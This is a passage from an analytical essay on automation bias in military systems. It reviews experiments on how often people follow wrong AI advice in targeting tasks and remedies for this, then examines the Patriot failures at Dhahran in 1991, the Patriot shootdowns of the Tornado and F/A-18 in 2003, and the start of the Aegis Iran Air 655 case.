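An operator who always overruled the machine would nearly always be wrong, and overruling it when it had correctly identified an incoming missile could kill the people the weapon was there to protect. If the machine's accuracy falls to 85% while the operator's stays at 90%, the operator is right in 61% of disagreements. Overruling the machine, which was algorithm aversion before its accuracy fell, is now good judgement. But the operator may not know that the machine's accuracy has changed.

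The stakes on each side matter as much as the odds. Let p be the probability that the target is hostile, W the number of people a wrong shot would kill and M the number a missed threat would kill. If the aim is to lose as few lives as possible, and both the shot and the threat would always hit, the crew should fire when

p > W / (W + M)

If a missile would kill 20 people and the aircraft it might be confused with carries two, the threshold for firing is 9%. If that aircraft could be an airliner carrying 200 people, the threshold is 91%. An alarm that is right 32% of the time, like the one in the earlier example where one object in a hundred was a target, would justify firing in the first case but not in the second. This calculation leaves out the option of waiting for more information, and the law, which may forbid a shot that would be justified by the numbers alone.

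It also shows how a reasonable reaction to false alarms can go wrong. After 20 false alarms in a row, most people would ignore the next one. But by the same method that gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean run, that record is consistent with alarms being right up to 14% of the time. This is above the 9% threshold for the crew, so ignoring the twenty-first alarm could still be a fatal mistake.

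## How often do people follow wrong machine advice, and what reduces it?

The calculations so far have relied on assumptions about how often a crew defers to a machine that is wrong. Researchers have begun to measure this with military-style tasks, and their results range from a few percent to about two-thirds. Much of that spread arises because they counted different things.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

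Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's. Participants learned a few identifying features and practised on five aircraft with feedback. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. After most of their first answers, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

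Horowitz and Kahn's main result is that people's chance of changing their answers after AI advice varied with their "AI background", a score combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20% at the lowest score, 25% at middle scores and 16% at the highest. They see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

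The rising part of the curve is based on plenty of data, but the falling part is based on much less. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Using the coefficients Horowitz and Kahn report, the curve falls to 16% only at a score of 1. The highest score in their data summary was 0.86, where the same equation gives about 19%.

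Switching answers was not always a mistake, since half the recommendations were right. The average respondent identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. One result hints that knowledge improved people's judgement as well as changing how often they switched. Among those who did worst on the practice aircraft, accuracy after the AI corrected a wrong first answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

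### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were taking a compulsory international relations course and received a small amount of course credit for participating. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error rates come only from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

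| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as an adjusted share of wrong-advice trials only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The 18.2% and 8.3% are shares of only the trials with wrong advice. Doubling the first pair gives 18.0% and 7.8%, close to the second pair. A small difference is expected because the second pair comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

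Even the higher pair of figures understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. During practice, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the test were as accurate as in practice, cadets who were initially correct switched to the wrong advice about 11% of the time (8.3/77), and civilians about 35% (18.2/52).

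Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of correct advice algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as prone to it as civilians. But their figures appear to include everyone who already had the right answer and kept it, since 45% of all trials is about nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Judging by the practice scores, these cases would account for about 38 of the cadets' 44 percentage points and 26 of the civilians' 45, leaving real rejections in about 6% of the cadets' trials and 19% of the civilians'. This estimate is rough, because people had less time in the test than in practice, but it suggests that the cadets may also have been better at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

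The paper suggests that West Point's military and AI training helped the cadets, but says it cannot prove this. The cadets also differed from the civilians in being much better at the task and more sceptical of AI. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than people, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points. Among civilians, those who agreed led by 27 points.

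Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the result either. In Horowitz and Kahn's fitted curve, switching peaks at a knowledge score of about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale and the civilians 0.25, so the curve predicts more switching among the cadets, but they switched less often. In the newer study's model, AI background had no detectable effect once cadets were separated from civilians.

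The comparison has other limits. The two groups took the test three years apart, so some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must reflect what happened in between. The test could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey, while the complacency that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed in 1993 appeared after about 20 minutes. The AI was right about half the time throughout the test, which is very different from what a crew experiences when a system succeeds for months before it starts to fail.

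### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred to the machine far more often in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify the symbol from memory. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot's script included a warning that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

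*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people made identifications and a robot sometimes disagreed. In the first, 135 people from a university reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Someone who reversed every time in the second experiment would have scored about 35%.

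A human-like appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box in 65.1%. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more. Those who gave way had initially been 50% confident on average, compared with 67% for those who held firm. This is a problem for a crew under jamming, because a degraded picture makes the operator less confident and the machine less accurate at the same time.

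The participants were civilians doing a memory test, and they had no evidence to recheck once the symbols had vanished. Holbrook and colleagues say they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes, not to model how militaries identify targets. The 67% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a trained analyst would defer to a machine, but it does show that people can defer heavily to one with no track record.

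### Three months with the same adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer relationship, in which 62 US military cadets worked through command-and-control exercises with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. At the end, each cadet faced a dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, and then recommended protecting civilians over soldiers.

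After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The share who changed was almost the same whether the adviser was a robot (49%) or a human (48%). After the opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original choice.

None of these choices was objectively wrong, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. It also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some people may have changed their minds just because they were asked again. The researchers did not run the dilemma at the start of the three months, so we can't tell whether familiarity made the robot more persuasive. Still, the officer trainees changed their answers easily, and in both directions, on a question about who should die.

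### Israeli personnel and American officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study on a military sample, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of overtrust, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a close replica of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. The findings and sample size come from the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

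*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky helped conduct. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, but giving them more detailed information eliminated the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

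That criticism is fair, but the comparison can't rule out over-reliance. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval. If personnel approve 60 when the intelligence comes from people and 50 when it comes from the AI, they trust the AI less than they trust people but still approve at least ten strikes they should have rejected. To detect over-reliance, a study has to include recommendations known to be wrong and count how many people accept them.

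Surveys of American officers also find caution, though they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. It used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Related work on battlefield systems varied nine features, according to the Modern War Institute. Service members in that work questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major power. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

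However, Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve technologies they do not trust, so their doubts may not keep a system out of use. This fits the weak link between trust and reliance that Patton and Wickens found. An officer's sceptical answer on a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the officer will catch an error on a screen.

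### Why the results disagree

The experiments are easier to compare if each result is expressed as the share of disagreements with the advice in which people changed their answers. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents changed 23% of their answers after advice of any kind. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it contradicted about half of their first answers, so they changed their answers in at most 46% of disagreements.

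| Group | Share of disagreements in which people gave way | Could they check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, wrong AI advice | About 11% (estimate) | Yes |
| Comparable civilians, wrong AI advice | About 35% (estimate) | Yes |
| Adults in nine countries, all advice | At most 46% | In about half the rounds |
| Students and others in the laboratory, random advice | 58% | No |
| Online volunteers, random advice | 67% | No |

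The pattern fits Romeo and Conti's finding that over-reliance depends heavily on how hard it is to verify the machine's answer. The table can't prove this, because the tasks and the people differ in too many other ways, but it suggests that a military worried about automation bias should look first at whether its operators have anything to check the machine's answers against.

The Israeli result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because people can follow a machine too readily and still follow a person more readily. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers most often for an extensively tested human analyst, ahead of an extensively tested AI. When the adviser was still in testing, however, they preferred the AI.

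The kind of decision probably also matters. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less likely to change a first answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", apparently because they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. The caution of the Israeli personnel may not carry over to air defence, because an officer who rejects a planned strike can usually ask for more intelligence, while a ship's crew that rejects a correct missile warning may be dead within a minute.

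### What a remedy has to improve

Making people more stubborn is an easy way to reduce automation bias, but it also makes them reject good advice. The trade-off is simple to work out for a task with two possible answers. Let h be the operator's accuracy alone and m the machine's, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the operator gives way with probability r if the machine is right and w if it is wrong. The accuracy of the final decision is then

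h + r·m(1 − h) − w·h(1 − m)

The second term is the share of decisions in which people correct an error because of the advice, and the third is the share in which the advice leads them to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

In an invented example, an operator who is right 90% of the time follows the machine's advice in 80% of disagreements, whether or not the advice is correct. A training course lowers that rate to 40% when the advice is wrong, but also to 70% when it is correct.

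| Machine's accuracy | Wrong decisions in 1,000 before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 28 | 34 |
| 50% | 420 | 245 |

The course makes the operator slightly worse with a good machine and much better with a bad one. A trainer who tested it only with a failing machine would miss the slight decline with a good one. The aircraft and drone-strike experiments have this weakness because their advice is right half the time, so anyone who can judge better than chance will be right more often by ignoring it.

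At West Point, the group with less than half the automation bias of the other had almost the same measured algorithm aversion, and perhaps less if the count included people who already agreed. This is an encouraging sign that reducing automation bias need not raise algorithm aversion, but the two groups differed in many ways. A better test would randomly assign people to a remedy and measure both errors before and after.

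### Judging first

A common proposal is to make operators commit to an answer before they see the machine's, so that its answer cannot influence their initial judgment. The aircraft, drone-strike and moral-dilemma experiments all did this, with cadets as well as civilians. None included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they do not measure how much this helps. Over-reliance can still be high with this method. Holbrook and colleagues' participants reversed more than half of their initial identifications when the robot disagreed.

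Judging first also takes time. An analyst reviewing a list of proposed targets has time for this, but an air-defence crew with only seconds to act probably does not. Where there is time, the method leaves a record of how often the operator and the machine disagree. A sudden rise in disagreements would be a useful sign that conditions have changed.

### Explanations

The Israeli experiments tested how soldiers respond to "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the basis for a recommendation. These features reduced aversion to AI and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky describes the effect as closing the gap in approval between AI and human intelligence.

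Closing the gap is an improvement if the AI's recommendations are right, because personnel stop rejecting good advice. But when the AI is wrong, the same explanation could help a bad strike win approval, and approval rates alone don't show which has happened.

Kahn and colleagues, drawing on Romeo and Conti's review, write that the most effective designs push users to verify the machine's answer independently. For example, an explanation that points an analyst to the original drone footage lets them check the answer, while one that says the vehicle "matches a known launcher" gives them a reason to stop looking. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which implies that the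 earlier evidence comes from civilians.

### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Participants in the aircraft experiments were told that their adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, which is a simple kind of uncertainty information. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, while the comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability and are therefore better calibrated.

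The cadets used the label sensibly, but it was worthless because both kinds of adviser were right at random. In this test, taking the label seriously only made cadets more willing to follow the advice. The same thing could happen in the field to a crew that relies on a test certificate or an on-screen confidence score after the front line has moved.

A general warning seems to do even less. Participants in the drone-strike experiment were warned that the robot was fallible, and most deferred to it anyway. A display of the machine's uncertainty should help to the extent that it changes from case to case and stays accurate in new conditions, which depends more on the machine than on the operator.

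### Training on failures and planted errors

In the military experiments, West Point's broad AI education comes closest to a training remedy for following wrong machine advice. Cadets were not randomly assigned to it, and it covers far more than how machines fail.

The best evidence that practice with failures helps comes from studies of civilians. In the 1993 flight-simulator study, people caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability varied. Kahn and colleagues quote a later review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Planting false labels in an operator's normal work would imitate that variation without making the machine itself less reliable. This seems promising for crews whose machine otherwise errs once in a thousand cases.

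Planted errors could raise aversion, though. Take the earlier operator who is right 90% of the time and works with a machine that is right 99% of the time. When they disagree, the machine is right in about 92% of cases. If a trainer plants enough false labels to bring its apparent accuracy down to 95%, the machine seems to be right in only 68% of disagreements:

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%

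An operator who learned from a mix of planted and real errors would overrule the real machine too often. Trainers can reduce this effect by revealing each planted error soon afterwards and keeping a separate score for the machine's real errors. They also need a reliable way to stop a planted false label from leading to a real shot.

Quick correction also matters because people can learn a machine's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which used a non-military classification task, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it, and carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. If soldiers learn the same way, switching off a faulty recogniser will not immediately restore the crew's own judgement, and trainers who leave false labels uncorrected may teach the errors.

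### A second person

Many militaries would naturally have a second person confirm the first one's decision. The experiments tested people who decided alone, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether this helps, and some of it is worrying. A well-tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, and the human assistant influenced cadets as much as the robot did in Tossell and colleagues' study. A second person who hears that the system classified a target as hostile and that the first operator agrees would have to resist both the machine's advice and a colleague's.

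Suppose each of two people misses 30% of the machine's errors when working alone. If they judge independently and either can stop the shot, they miss 9% together. If the second person hears the first one's verdict and gives way half the time when they would otherwise have objected, the pair misses 19.5%:

0.30 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.195

That is still better than one person's 30%, but the improvement is only half what an independent second check would bring. The second person should answer before hearing from the first, and preferably before seeing the machine's label.

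## What went wrong with the Patriot in 1991 and 2003?

In February 1991, a US Army Patriot air-defence battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British jet and an American one. In both wars, the Army used the system in conditions its designers had not planned for, and by 2003 it had also trained its crews to trust the computer.

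### An automatic mode meant for nuclear war

Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing because it gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement.

When Hawley asked where the automatic mode's logic came from, an engineer at one of the main contractors said his colleagues had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing readily made sense for Safeguard. If a missed warhead could kill 100,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, the earlier rule for comparing the two losses favours firing even when the chance of a real warhead is only 0.002%. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft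 fly and tracks are more ambiguous.

The story about Safeguard rests on one remembered conversation, but the Army knew about the mismatch from its own studies. Hawley found in his early work that the automatic logic was too brittle to use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Intercepting a ballistic missile takes too many steps in too little time for a person to direct each one, so crews switched to automatic.

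### The missile that Patriot missed at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery protecting the area had been running for more than 100 hours and never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, traces the failure to how the computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second since start-up as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be, it had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying by 0.1. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimal, and Patriot's 1970s computer kept only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 95 billionths of a second short. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million such ticks, so the total error was

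3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

After Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the system calculates a "range gate", the area where the missile should appear next, and ignores everything outside it. According to GAO, a clock error shifts the gate by the missile's speed multiplied by the error. GAO's table implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second and a shift of 687 metres, while the Scud speed in its text, 3,750 miles per hour, would give a shift of about 575 metres. At either speed, the battery at Dhahran would have lost track of the Scud, because Patriot did so once the gate had shifted by 50%, and the battery had been running for five times as long as it took to reach that point.

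| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50%, track lost |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The Army had most of this information two weeks earlier. On 11 February it received Israeli recordings that showed the 20% shift after eight hours. Multiplying both figures by 2.5 would have given the 20-hour limit, but GAO found that officials never used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that other users did not leave their systems on for eight hours or more. On 21 February they warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds.

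The Army also released a software fix on 16 February. GAO says the fix reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right, since the tape carrying the fix still had to travel within the country.

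The designers had expected Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days. A battery that restarted every eight hours could have had a perfect record, but that record wouldn't have shown how it performed in its twenty-first hour of continuous operation. The crew could hardly have compensated for the fault, because the system discarded the missile's radar echoes and gave them no warning to question.

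In *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers. This explanation fits the evidence well, since the programmers understood the error and could correct it but did not know how soldiers were using the system.

### What the Army learned from 1991

After the 1991 war, the Army had great confidence in Patriot. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, quotes General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition, predicting that historians would single out Patriot as "the key" to the war. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that they had downed no more than four of 47. The argument went on for years, and *Technical Debate over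 Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews it at length.

Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. A series of operational tests showed that the system's automatic logic sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct this problem, and operators' training never covered it. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

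In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode. He recalls that an officer who investigated the 2003 shootdowns told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened". The 1992 version was never published, so the evidence for how closely it matched events is mostly Hawley's own account. A later version was published after the shootdowns, in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). This version also credits the automatic mode with successful intercepts in both wars.

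### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, gives the fullest official account of what happened next.

As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery detected it and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The computer's criteria for such missiles, which home in on radars, covered the many types in use around the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have.

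The battery then queried the aircraft's IFF transponder in Mode 4, the encrypted mode, and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that this relay was too slow for anyone at headquarters to check the track in time.

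The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They launched in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile killed both airmen. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Patriot's computer treats a missing IFF reply as one sign that an object is a missile, and the crew had little else to check the computer's classification against. A single broken transponder therefore made the computer more likely to misclassify the aircraft and the crew less likely to notice the error. The crew decided to fire, so requiring human approval would not by itself have saved the aircraft.

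Two days later, when pilots already had good reason to fear Patriots, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy system and fired a missile. Nobody was hurt, though Ding says the missile destroyed the battery.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some units began keeping their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted to check again before anything fired. A launcher on standby could not fire until someone brought it back to ready. But if the computer already had a target on its list, the routine order to bring a launcher to ready would also cause it to fire.

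On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. Each report made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

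Hawley gives a different account of the final events, in which radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet.

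Both accounts of the track could be true if the interference came from radars following a real aircraft. Ding reports that Patriot radars close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same plane. John Pike, a defence analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to run so many batteries so near one another. But the accounts disagree about whether the officer meant to fire. Investigators had little evidence to settle such questions because none of the battalion's data recorders were working, according to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a reporter who had travelled with the unit.

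If neighbouring radars caused the false track, agreement between two batteries was much weaker evidence of a real missile than it seemed. The crews appear to have treated the second battery's report as independent of the first. In a hypothetical example, 50 of every 51 tracks reported by the first battery are false, and the second battery detects every real missile. If the second battery showed the same false track only 1% of the time, its agreement would raise the odds of a real missile to two to one. If shared interference made it show the same false track 80% of the time, the odds would still be 40 to one against a real missile.

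Riggs's unnamed sources add that the operators could have opened a display showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone opened it. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen began to show White's flight leader as a missile. That battery was further from the danger and had more time. Its officers held their fire despite orders to launch, examined the flight data and let the aircraft go.

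The next day, the battery that had shot White down lost contact with its command centre, and its system showed 15 incoming missiles at once. The officers had authority to fire but no longer trusted the system, so they did nothing. Riggs's sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft, which would make this the right choice, but it would have been disastrous if any had been real missiles.

### Who or what was to blame

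Some investigators blamed the operators. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the interceptors after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the public summary gave no details. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence by the crew that hit the Tornado.

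Others blamed equipment. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because it had almost no links for sharing information with other radars and aircraft. Raytheon, which built Patriot, stressed these wider problems when MIT Technology Review asked about the system. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, blamed the software. The physicist Theodore Postol suspected radar interference and a fault in the interceptors' homing, because they had turned sharply to reach aircraft that were not where the supposed missiles should have been.

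Hawley mainly blames training and command climate, and the design decisions behind them. He quotes Army investigators who described a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They criticised training for its "rote drills" and considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts. Kahn and colleagues likewise attribute automation bias in Patriot's use to organisational policies, and contrast Patriot with the Navy's Aegis.

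Ding points to an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. Developers fix the requirements first and hear from operators only near the end, when changing the design costs too much. He doubts that more experienced crews could have reduced the risk by much, because they would still have had little time and poor information.

The Tornado case supports nearly all of these explanations. A working transponder would have prevented the shot, and narrower criteria or a crew trained to wait probably would have too. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. But not all of these remedies would have helped the F/A-18. If the crews were looking at a missile that did not exist, there may have been no transponder at that spot to answer. Better training could have helped in both cases. The battery that spared White's flight leader is evidence against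 Ding's doubts, though the account relies on unnamed sources and that crew had more time. Ding is more persuasive about why crews had to catch the software's errors at all, since testers had already seen it misclassify tracks.

### What changed and what did not

The Air Force, which controlled the airspace, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can ask for permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule did no harm. The rule was still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

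Later changes were more careful. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It replaced the improvised use of standby, so an order to get ready was no longer also an order to fire. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong.

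Britain focused on the aircraft. The inquiry recommended more research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail, and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, also called for every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and for cockpit warnings to cover every way the transponder could fail.

The Army did less than Hawley asked. He wanted crews to base their trust on experience of when the system works and when it does not, training to include "tough cases", and developers to test designs with skilled operators while there was still time to change them. His team ran a trial course of repeated, coached practice, which produced good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which his team considered more important. By 2017,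 training was not substantially longer, and routine postings still moved people on before they became proficient. The Pentagon's test director had also concluded, after a user test of Patriot, that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 kept recurring in operational tests after the one in 2006, especially when operators faced something they had not seen or trained for. He calls the performance of crews who learn by rote brittle, in the same sense as the computer's logic. Such a crew adds little protection, because an unusual situation is likely to make both the crew and the computer fail. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Rehearsing the Tornado and F/A-18 incidents is useful, but crews who already know them will not be surprised.

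More human control also adds risk, because an operator who hesitates with Weapon Safe on lets a real missile through. Hawley still supports highly automatic operation against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, where crews who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed. His account predates 2023, when Ukraine began using Patriot against raids that mix ballistic missiles with slower weapons. In such a raid, a crew may need the automatic mode for some targets and its own judgement for others within the same few minutes.

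## What do the Aegis shootdowns of 1988 and 2024 show?

The US Navy defends its cruisers and destroyers with Aegis, which links the long-range SPY-1 radar to computers and missile launchers. Like Patriot, Aegis has an automatic firing mode, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* reports that the Navy prefers its crews' judgement to the machine's, while the Army did the reverse. Aegis crews still fired on the wrong aircraft in 1988 and 2024. A person decided to shoot both times, so the question is what the crews believed about their equipment and why.

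### What Aegis recorded about Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles destroyed it, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare the crew's account with the ship's data tapes.

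| | What Aegis recorded at launch | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

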